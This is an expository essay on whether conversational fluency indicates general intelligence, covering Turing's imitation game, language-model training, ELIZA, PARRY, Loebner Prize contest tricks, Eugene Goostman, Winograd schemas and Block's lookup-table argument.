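# Conversational shortcuts and general intelligence: is one breakthrough missing, or do the parts already exist?

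## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

A conversation program is a computer program that exchanges written messages with a person. The first well-known one, ELIZA, dates from 1966 and used a small set of rules. Its successors today are language models, which are neural networks (many simple calculating units connected together) that engineers train on enormous amounts of text. Many people cannot tell their messages from a person's. This history raises two questions. How much human conversation can a machine produce without general intelligence? And does general intelligence in machines require one discovery that nobody has made yet, or can it be built by joining parts that already exist?

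Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do, though authors differ on exactly what counts. The computer scientist Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, for instance, means systems "able to range across widely differing tasks and contexts", rather than narrow systems that each do one task. The physicist David Deutsch takes the missing-idea view, that AGI still needs one discovery or very few. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes the existing-parts view, that the components exist or nearly do and the remaining work is integration and engineering.

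People ordinarily judge a mind by its talk, and this ties the two questions together. A program's fluency is evidence of general intelligence only so far as programs without general intelligence would fail to be fluent. In the terms of probability theory, someone who meets a fluent program should multiply the odds that it has general intelligence by this ratio:

P(fluent talk | general intelligence) / P(fluent talk | no general intelligence)

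The top of the fraction is close to 1, since a system with the full range of human abilities could presumably hold a conversation. The result therefore depends mostly on the bottom, the share of systems without general intelligence that could talk fluently. If that share were one in a hundred, fluent talk would multiply the odds of general intelligence about a hundredfold, and a machine that passed for a person would be a sign that little remained to discover or combine. If it were nine in ten, the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.1, and the machine's talk would barely affect the dispute over AGI.

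### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for machines. He began with the question of whether machines can think, which he found "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes as more precise: whether a digital computer could do well in what he called the imitation game.

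Three people play the first version of the game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, questions both, and must say at the end which is the man. A tries to make C answer wrongly. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though the man can also claim to be the woman. A and B type their answers, ideally by teleprinter, so that C can't judge by tone of voice. Then a machine takes A's place, and later in the paper a man takes B's. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether C would decide wrongly as often with the machine playing as in the game between the man and the woman.

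Copeland (2004), in his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, reads that comparison as the rule for scoring the test. According to the entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some commentators instead take the pass mark from a forecast Turing made later in the paper, while others require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many games should be played.

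C must judge the players by their words alone, without seeing, touching or hearing them, and cannot demand a practical demonstration when a player boasts of strength or good looks. The machine is allowed to lie. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking but not a definition of it, because he accepted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking, yet do it in such an unhuman way that it failed the game.

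Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computer could thus meet his standard even if the interrogator were right in seven games out of ten. The storage he specified is about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the figure he gave for the Manchester computer of his day. He also expected that by the end of the century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". In 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he put success in the unrestricted game at least a hundred years away. However, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges already took one language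 model for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute games.

Turing chose conversation because he wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He wrote that no engineer could make convincing human skin, and that there would be little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. Typed questions and answers can also cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his own examples include a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, arithmetic and a chess endgame. He likened the game to the oral examinations teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Follow-up questions make such an examination hard to pass by rote. In the one he imagined, the questioner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.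 The questioner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine has to explain that the phrase means a typical one.

Before he chose language, Turing described a similar game played with chess in a 1948 report, which *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines in detail. A rather poor chess player sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a human operator works through by hand, and Turing reported that the player may find it quite difficult to tell which. Chess also kept the players' bodies out of the test, since moves can be sent as notation. The demand for language came from Turing's critics, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025). In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, and Michael Polanyi, a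 chemist turned philosopher, dismissed chess as bound by rules, and critics of this kind held that machines would never master language. If that history is right, Turing adopted a test that his critics expected machines to fail.

Turing also wrote, in 1948, that whether people see intelligence in a thing depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that a person who has found out the rules of its behaviour may see none. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, criticises the test for this dependence on the judge, since it does not directly measure whether a computer behaves intelligently, only whether people think it behaves like another person. Gonçalves replies that Turing meant the game for machines that had learned, and that he excluded machines engineered specially to pass. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing called it "a gross form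 of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they shaped it into a form fixed in advance. This is a fair reading of Turing, but it does not help the interrogator much, because a typed transcript does not show what kind of machine produced it. Anyone who wants to know has to examine the method behind the replies.

### How a language model works

Turing expected a machine to gain most of its ability by learning. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate some sixty people might write the whole program by hand in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a simple program, something like a child's mind, and then educate it, partly by rewards and punishments.

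Language models also get their abilities by learning, though the process looks little like a child's schooling. A model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Shadbolt records that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* says that the models the company released in June 2026 were trained on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (artificially generated) data. A network trained this far can continue almost any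 text plausibly, and further training makes it useful. Engineers give it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. To train reasoning, they set problems whose answers a program can check, such as problems in mathematics or coding, and the model comes to produce long intermediate working before it answers. To train tool use, they reward it for producing commands, such as a web search or a piece of code, at the right moments. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. When somebody uses the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. It produces one token, adds that to the conversation, and repeats until the reply is complete. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted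 in *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements were coming increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training.

As of December 2026, the strongest models write software, carry out long tasks with tools, and produce new results in mathematics and science. In June, Anthropic reported leading scores for its Mythos 5 in coding, reasoning, long tasks, vision and life-science research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model that followed in September reports further gains, including in "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning".

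### Shortcut, component, integration, breakthrough

A shortcut is a method that gives output that looks right in the usual cases without the ability the output seems to show, and that fails when the cases change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a pupil who memorises a history chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam and gets better marks than a classmate who has spent weeks trying to understand the period. They define a neural network as relying on a shortcut if its rule succeeds on test material drawn in the same way as its training material but fails on material that differs systematically. For example, a network that has in effect learnt to detect grass can label pictures of cows very well but fail when the cow is on a beach. To expose such a rule, a tester has to change something the shortcut depends on,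 because more questions of the usual sort will not reveal it.

In engineering terms, a component is a working method for one function. A thermostat is a component of a central-heating system, and the components of a mind would include methods for memory, planning and perception. The economist Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, points out that each component of a technology is itself a technology, with a purpose and usually components of its own, in a hierarchy that can run five or six layers deep. So whether a component of AGI "already exists" depends partly on which layer one means.

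Integration means joining components so that they support one another and run as one system. A dictionary definition that the Karolinska Institutet reproduces emphasizes that the parts were developed separately, and NASA gives the purpose as ensuring that the elements "function as a whole". A boiler, radiators and a thermostat may each work perfectly and still leave a house cold if the fitter has put the thermostat right above a radiator, where it reads warm air and shuts the boiler off too soon. Some integration activities, such as system tests, can take many years, according to NASA.

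A breakthrough is a single advance that gets past an obstacle that more of the same effort would not. For example, someone pushing on a stuck door makes a small breakthrough when they notice that it slides. In technology, the word refers to at least three achievements, which can happen decades apart.

One kind of breakthrough is a new theory, which explains why something is possible or how it works. In 1936 Turing showed on paper that a single universal machine could compute anything that any such machine could compute, though he had not built one. Another kind is a new method, a procedure that gets a result people could not get before. An example is the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* describes how it was built up from existing ways to isolate DNA, separate its strands, attach primers (short starter pieces) and rebuild double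 strands. The third kind is a first working machine. Turing judged that Charles Babbage had "all the essential ideas" of the digital computer in the nineteenth century, but Babbage never completed his Analytical Engine, and working digital computers came only about a hundred years later.

The history of penicillin shows how much the date of a breakthrough depends on what counts as one. According to Arthur, John Tyndall noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1876. Alexander Fleming noticed it again in 1928 and, unlike Tyndall, stated a use for it and began experiments towards a treatment. A team of Oxford biochemists with skills Fleming lacked produced a usable drug 13 years later.

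The phrase "a breakthrough to AGI" has the same ambiguity. The first system that people agree to call AGI would be a breakthrough in the sense of a first working machine, whichever view of how to get there is correct. The missing-idea view is the stronger claim that a theory or method is also missing, and that progress depends on finding it. The existing-parts view is compatible with any number of new methods along the way, and rules out only that success depends on a single one of them.

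## How early programs imitated conversation

The conversation programs that came before neural networks have the easiest methods to examine, because people wrote most of their rules by hand and often published them. These rules show how several of the programs persuaded people that they were talking to a human.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained how the program worked, partly because he expected readers who understood it to think "I could have written that" and stop regarding it as intelligent.

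ELIZA consists of a general program and a script, which lists keywords and their instructions. The best-known script plays a psychotherapist. A keyword can have a rank, a substitute word, and one or more decomposition patterns, which are templates for cutting a sentence into pieces. Each pattern has reassembly rules, which build a reply from the pieces. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, and a number in a reassembly rule stands for the piece in that position. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compares these patterns to simple regular expressions, which programmers use to search text.

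ELIZA uses most of this machinery to answer one sentence in the conversation Weizenbaum published. The user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA reads from left to right and discards "Well" when it reaches the comma without having found a keyword. The next word, "my", is a keyword of rank 2. The script replaces it with "your" and replaces "me" with "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here". ELIZA then tries the patterns listed under "my". The first needs "your" followed at some point by a word the script labels as family, such as "mother", and "boyfriend" has no such label. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), fits any sentence with "your" in it. Its first reassembly rule is (YOUR 3), so ELIZA types "Your boyfriend made you come here".

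Ranks determine which keyword ELIZA responds to when a sentence contains several. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "I" comes first and would produce something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum gave "everybody" a higher rank because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody particular in mind, and ELIZA can then ask who it is. The highest rank in the published script, 50, goes to "computer" and related words, which lead to replies such as "Do computers worry you". Each time a pattern matches, the program moves to the next reassembly rule under it, so a user who makes the same kind of remark twice gets two different answers.

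If ELIZA finds no keyword, it can print a remark that suits almost anything, such as "Please go on". It can also use a more impressive fallback, a reply stored earlier in the conversation. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it for later. Near the end of the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and ELIZA prints a stored question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program selected this question because it was the oldest reply in the store, though it reads like the insight of a therapist who has been listening for a connection.

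The published conversation apparently showed what the program could do without embellishment. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team ran Weizenbaum's original code on a restored version of its old operating system. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the published dialogue except in two places. The recovered code lacks some functions that the script calls for.

Weizenbaum chose the role of therapist for ELIZA because it is one of the few in which a speaker can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. She assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that she makes this assumption herself. She then credits her partner with background knowledge and reasoning that she has supplied. He reported that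 some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

Weizenbaum also proposed judging understanding by whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, a better test than whether it could keep a conversation going. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands might infer that he is widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded almost everything the user typed. Weizenbaum thought a program would have to reveal its misunderstandings before it could learn from people, whereas a main aim of ELIZA's design had been to conceal them.

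### PARRY

A few years later, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built a program, later known as PARRY, that played a patient instead of a therapist. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes the patient as a 28-year-old post office clerk who has quarrelled with a bookmaker and fears that gangsters will take revenge.

PARRY tests each sentence for words and phrases that its rules classify as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital", for example, counts as an attempt to control the patient. The result changes three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20. Insults raise anger and threats raise fear, according to the formula

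new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

where r depends on the remark. If an insult has an r of one half, it raises anger from 0 to 10, but a second one straight afterwards raises it only from 10 to 15. After each exchange anger drops by 1 and fear by 0.3, while mistrust drops by only 0.05 and has a minimum that goes up every time the interviewer frightens or angers the program. An interviewer who has offended PARRY early on can calm it down but will not regain its trust.

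These numbers help determine which list the next reply comes from. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, explained that the program picks most of its replies ready-made instead of composing them word by word. When it detects an insult while anger is high and the other two levels are moderate, it chooses a hostile reply such as "Do you know what you are doing?" Unlike ELIZA, PARRY therefore has a state that lasts from one remark to the next and gives its replies a consistent tone. Its grasp of language is hardly better than ELIZA's, but the paranoia it simulates makes this less noticeable. When PARRY can't interpret a question, it may return to horse racing, bookmakers or the underworld. Colby and colleagues noted that this looks like the rigidity typical of paranoia, and that a paranoid listener's habit of picking out threatening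 words and ignoring their context is an "obvious advantage" to a program that works by keywords.

Colby, Hilf and colleagues then tested the program on psychiatrists in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971). They asked eight psychiatrists to interview patients by teletype and rate their paranoia from 0 to 9, without telling them that one of the "patients" might be a program. A member of the team corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached PARRY. Another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. Of the 41 judges, 15 rated the program as more paranoid than the human patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and 6 rated them equal. These nearly even totals combine results for two versions of the program. Judges rated the strong version, which had delusions about the underworld, more paranoid than the patient by 11 to 2, and the weak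 version, which was merely suspicious, less paranoid by 18 to 4. The experiment showed that the team could adjust how paranoid the program seemed, but it is weaker evidence that either version was indistinguishable from a patient.

In the better-known experiment, the judges did know that a computer was involved. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists picked at random and asked them which was which. Forty-one replied, of whom 21 were right and 20 wrong. In case psychiatrists were unfamiliar with programs, the team then tried 100 members of a society for computing professionals. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 wrong. Both groups did about as well as if they had guessed at random. With only 41 psychiatrists, though, their result is also compatible with a true success rate from about 36 to 66 per cent.

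A more serious weakness is that the judges could only read the interviews. Colby and Hilf deliberately kept the program secret from the psychiatrists who conducted them, so that they would not ask "irrelevant questions". As a result, nobody in the experiment had a chance to ask a question designed to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) quotes Weizenbaum's objection, a parody in which Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as such a patient would, "not at all", and that would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

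### The Loebner Prize

From 1991, programmers could try such methods at an annual contest based on the Turing test, in which judges tried to identify the machines. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered a small prize for the most human-like program and promised $100,000 for the first to pass the test in full. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, was a referee at the first contest, in Boston.

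The organisers knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they gave each one a single topic and told the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges, all members of the public, each talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes apiece. They mistook a program for a person eight times out of a possible sixty. Five of those mistakes involved the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges also mistook one of the people, an expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one because she knew too much.

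Shieber regarded Weintraub's choice of topic as a clever dodge, because an irrelevant answer is a failure in a program that is supposed to discuss Burgundy wines but not in one that is supposed to be whimsical. He called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", since Colby's program had also played a character people expect to give strange replies. After the contest, he asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

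In 1995 the organisers allowed the judges to talk about anything, and the programs did considerably worse, according to Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*. This is how a shortcut behaves when the cases change, although the judges had changed too and now all came from the computer industry. Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, read the transcripts of earlier contests and set out to beat the established entrants with a program written in a single month. It worked through its methods in a fixed order:

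1. Look for keywords in the judge's sentence and give a ready-written reply that the program has not yet used.
2. If there is none, check for the usual traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answer with a joke.
3. Otherwise, generate a random sentence by choosing each word according to which words followed the previous two in a body of text, and use the result if it contains enough of the judge's keywords.
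4. Otherwise, put the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates.
5. If even that fails, accuse the judge of bad grammar or something similar.
6. As a last resort, use whatever the random generator produces.

The program won the 1996 contest. Its first step shows how unevenly such programs perform. For common small-talk questions, such as where it came from, Hutchens had written replies in his own voice about Perth in Western Australia. The program used its later steps for anything he had not anticipated.

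Other entrants tried harder to influence what the judges would ask. Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, invented a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, so judges would not expect him to know about books, newspapers or evening television. The cleaner was in trouble at work over a stolen radio and mentioned it as soon as possible, because Whalen hoped judges would ask about it and had prepared answers. In the transcript that Hutchens reprints, the method works well when the judge asks where the cleaner works or why his boss is angry, but badly when the judge objects to his swearing and gets "Huh?" and "Beats me". Whalen found that judges preferred to introduce their own topics. A simpler way to control the conversation is to ask questions. Discover's *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* quotes a conversation in which a judge asks the program Eugene Goostman "how's tricks?"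 The program replies that it didn't understand the question, and when the judge explains, it asks what the judge does for a living.

Strong opinions have a similar effect, because people tend to argue with provocative remarks. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that CONVERSE, which won the 1997 contest, expressed opinions about Bill Clinton and a lesbian couple he had received at the White House the night before. Using recent news presumably helped too, because people don't expect a machine to mention something that happened the previous night.

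Whalen concluded that judges had little patience with "I don't know" and preferred an irrelevant reply. Hutchens's templates disguised the admission of ignorance by repeating the judge's own words, so that "What is a glooble?" produced "I don't know what a glooble is". He also found that word-for-word repetition of a program's earlier replies was the surest sign of a machine, and he made sure his program avoided it.

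Some tricks relied on how a program typed rather than what it said. Judges in Hutchens's time could watch each message appear as it was typed, so he simulated human typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. One entrant made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions.

### Insults and a teenager from Odessa

All these programs had trouble staying consistent. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* mentions one that claimed to be "happily married" and later to be "still looking for love". Each statement was plausible, but the program did not keep track of what it had already said. Keeping track is hard, but an argument doesn't require it, as the Irish computer scientist Mark Humphrys found after he put a program called MGonz online in 1989. One user argued with it for an hour and a half, apparently convinced that it was a person.

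MGonz used the same pattern matching as ELIZA, but it insulted its users. If somebody typed "You are" followed by an insult, it might deny the charge and call the user insulting, or admit it and ask whether that was a crime, repeating the user's words in either case. Harmless remarks could also set off abuse at random. *How my program passed the Turing Test* describes the program as pure stimulus and response, with "absolutely no memory" of earlier messages. Most conversations would soon reveal this, because someone asking a friend for advice, for example, expects the answer to fit what she said five minutes ago. In a quarrel, however, each insult answers the one before it, and nobody is surprised when the other side ignores a reasonable point or changes the subject. A column reposted as *Turing test was passed in 1989* concluded that Humphrys had succeeded by making the human less sophisticated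 instead of the program more so. One angry user is weak evidence of how often this would work, but the case shows that a long conversation can be no harder for a program than a short one.

The program Eugene Goostman lowered the standard more gently, by claiming to be a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine who spoke English as a second language. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London, where thirty judges had five-minute typed conversations. A third of them took Eugene for a human, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The organisers had taken their pass mark of 30 per cent from Turing's forecast for the year 2000.

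The program owed much of its success to its persona. A judge could put odd grammar down to the foreign language, gaps in knowledge to the boy's age, and abrupt changes of subject to both. Earlier programs had used the same idea. One in the 1991 contest posed as a seven-year-old, and Shieber asked who could fail to give such a child the benefit of the doubt. An Australian entry later in the decade claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Judges would not expect a child with poor English to handle most of the subjects that Turing wanted an interrogator to be able to raise, so the 2014 result satisfied little more than the literal terms of his forecast.

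### Better questions

Shieber thought that contests like the Loebner Prize were bound to reward trickery, because research that would eventually matter might not improve anyone's score in the meantime. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the aerofoil, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the organisers announce that the field has made little progress. A Loebner Prize organiser had said something very similar about the twenty-five years since ELIZA.

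Shieber thought restricting the topic did not help because it left the task as hard as before, just as a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers is no easier to build than one that multiplies all numbers. Henry Kremer founded a prize in 1959 that did lead to human-powered flight. It set a task just beyond existing technology, and a team led by Paul MacCready won it in 1977. Shieber saw no such task for conversation at the time. He thought a behavioural test would be either far too hard or open to simple tricks, so he suggested that a committee give prizes for promising research instead.

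In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque thought that a better choice of questions could solve the problem. He based his questions on an example by Terry Winograd, who had built a very different kind of early program, SHRDLU. It simulated a robot moving toy blocks, and could answer questions about how many blocks were outside a box or why it had moved one, because it had information about the blocks and its own actions. Hutchens thought this approach was sensible, but that SHRDLU would have no chance in a Turing test because it could talk only about its blocks.

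A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two but contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it refers to the suitcase. Almost anyone who knows about trophies and suitcases can answer at once. A program has to choose one of two answers, so it can't use the Loebner Prize tricks of joking, changing the subject or asking a question back. Grammar doesn't determine the answer either, and since the two sentences share nearly all their words, Levesque expected that counting which words tend to occur together would not be enough.

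Programs did poorly on the test for a few years. At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best one got 58 per cent right, while guessing would have got about half. By 2019 language models with extra training on similar problems scored around 90 per cent, close to the human level, and researchers, including two who had designed the test with Levesque, came to regard it as beaten. Few of them took this as proof that the models had common sense, because the schemas had ruled out the tricks people knew about in 2011 but the models might have used others.

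### The listener's share

The hand-written programs all relied on people to make sense of their output, which people readily do. ELIZA's user supplied the reason for its question about boats, PARRY's readers supplied a diagnosis, and Eugene's judges supplied a childhood in Odessa. Shieber compared this to seeing ships in clouds, and pointed out that we need sensitivity to faint patterns to perceive and learn at all. People may also reach a conclusion that the programmer did not intend. While Colby's team was still developing PARRY, three clinicians diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues traced this to the program's poor understanding of language, which caused irrelevant replies that the clinicians took for a symptom.

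How strongly a program's fluency suggests general intelligence depends a good deal on who is talking to it. A sympathetic listener will find many programs fluent that have no general intelligence, and so learns little from finding another. An examiner who asks for conclusions, repeats questions and types nonsense learns more, because fewer programs without general intelligence will still seem fluent. When no person is in the conversation, the appearance of fluency largely disappears. Hutchens reprints an exchange between PARRY and ELIZA in which each program answers the other and neither says anything new. At one point PARRY says "I don't get you", and ELIZA swaps the pronouns and asks, "Do you wish that you did get I?"

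## Could a table of stored replies hold any conversation?

Jason Hutchens's program did best on the questions he had foreseen, because he had written replies to them. If a programmer could foresee every question, the program could be nothing more than a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made reply. A judge could not expose it by changing the subject or typing gibberish, since the table would have a suitable reply to that too.

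*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) traces the idea of a table of stored replies to the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who mentioned it in 1956 as a disadvantage of Turing's test. It is usually called the "blockhead" argument, after the philosopher Ned Block, who worked it out in full. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls the possibility of memorised behaviour the best argument against all such tests.

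### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block set out to refute the view that being intelligent is just being able to behave intelligently. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than other people. He first fixed the view's obvious weaknesses. Turing's test relies on a judge, but ELIZA had shown that a program can easily fool people, and a prejudiced judge might reject a real intelligence because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a sensible reply. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, is still intelligent. On the repaired view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

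His argument against it runs as follows:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one party types is sensible. A very large and clever team, with enough time and money, could in principle list them all.
3. A simple machine could store the list and take its replies from it.
4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything that anyone typed during the hour. The same method would work for a test of any other fixed length.
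5. The machine would have no intelligence.
6. The capacity to converse sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The list is easiest to picture as a tree. The team writes one reply to each of the judge's possible opening remarks. Every possible response to that reply starts a new branch, for which the team writes another reply, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the machine in character, they might always write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. In an example from *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), the judge types "It's so sunny today" and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to lying, the machine follows the branch for that admission. It would never claim to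 be happily married and later say it was looking for love, because whoever wrote the later reply could see the whole conversation up to that point.

Most of the dispute concerns the fifth step. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own intelligence. Block added that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because it does only the most elementary processing, finding a match and printing the next line. But he thought a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it, and that Martians whose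 minds worked quite differently from ours might too.

A critic might object that the machine depends on a time limit the team knows in advance. Block answered that people have limits too, since no human could pass a five-hundred-year test.

### The size of the table

The number of branches depends on how many different things a judge might type. Shieber uses an estimate that Shannon made in 1951, according to which English text carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. A bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so five bits per word means that the next word is about as hard to predict as a choice among 2^5, or 32, equally likely words. If the judge types 100 words in all, the number of branches is

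32^100 = 2^500 ≈ 3 × 10^150

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a billion replies, the table would need more than 10^60 such universes.

| Words typed by the judge | Branches |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^15 |
| 20 | 10^30 |
| 54 | 2 × 10^81 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^150 |
| 200 | 10^301 |
| 1,000 | 10^1505 |

The table grows exponentially, because each extra word multiplies the number of replies it must store. At 100 bytes per reply, a table for ten words would take up about 110 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. A table for fifty-four words would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe.

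This calculation counts only the judge's words, because the machine needs just one reply at each point. It also assumes that the judge writes typical English. A judge who picked words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 could produce 10^400 different sequences of 100 words, and a complete table would have to cover those too. Many remarks could share a reply, though, since it rarely matters whether somebody types "hi" or "hello". If half the information in the judge's words made no difference to the right reply, the table for 100 words would shrink to about 10^75 branches, but a judge who typed 200 words would bring it back to 3 × 10^150. The table would still grow exponentially with the number of words the judge typed.

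Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. Block took a figure of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, guessed that 10^15 of them made sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 strings. McDermott allowed the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words with a few invented ones and some punctuation. This gave about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn and more than 10^17,000 positions for an hour-long conversation of fifty exchanges.

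### Who would write it?

Block imagined a team of people writing the replies. McDermott objects that such a machine would not be a fair contestant, because the judge would really be talking to the team. An actor who sat at a keyboard during the test and typed Aunt Bertha's answers would plainly be cheating, he argues. An enormous troupe of actors could instead try to guess the judge's next remark, with each actor recording an answer to one possibility and a program playing back the answer that fits. The judge would still be talking to an actor, only with a delay. The troupe could prepare two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually the whole hour, and McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors. Block did see a difference, since nothing the judge types reaches the people who wrote the replies, but he agreed that the intelligence on display was theirs.

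McDermott also describes a way to make the table without any writers. Suppose researchers had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Another program could run the model on every possible opening remark, store the replies, and then do the same for every possible second remark. McDermott shows that this takes standard techniques for speeding up programs to an absurd extreme. The model might store her husband's name, Herb, in one place and look it up when necessary. The finished table no longer has that record, and "Herb" appears in every branch where the judge asks for the name. No reply has changed at any stage. McDermott finds no stage at which the intelligence could have disappeared, and concludes that if the model was intelligent, nobody can dismiss the table as unintelligent.

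This does not quite show that the table thinks, because a gradual change can still be a large one. Block could say that the thinking happened while the model was running and that only the results remain, much as a recording of a pianist preserves the notes but not the skill. McDermott is more persuasive about what making the table would require. Unless it appeared by accident, its makers would need either a vast number of intelligent people or a working model of a mind. The table therefore could not save anyone from having to work out how to build a machine that converses, because making the table without human writers would require such a machine in the first place.

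### What an impossible machine can prove

Block knew that his machine was far too big to build, but replied that it only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a definition has to fit every case that anyone can coherently describe. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, he pointed out, this would refute it, even if the critic had no better definition. He also suggested that the machine might be physically possible in a part of the universe where matter was infinitely divisible, so that its tapes would fit inside a human head. Shieber later replied that physics limits the information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. This doesn't affect Block's main argument, which doesn't require the machine to be physically possible.

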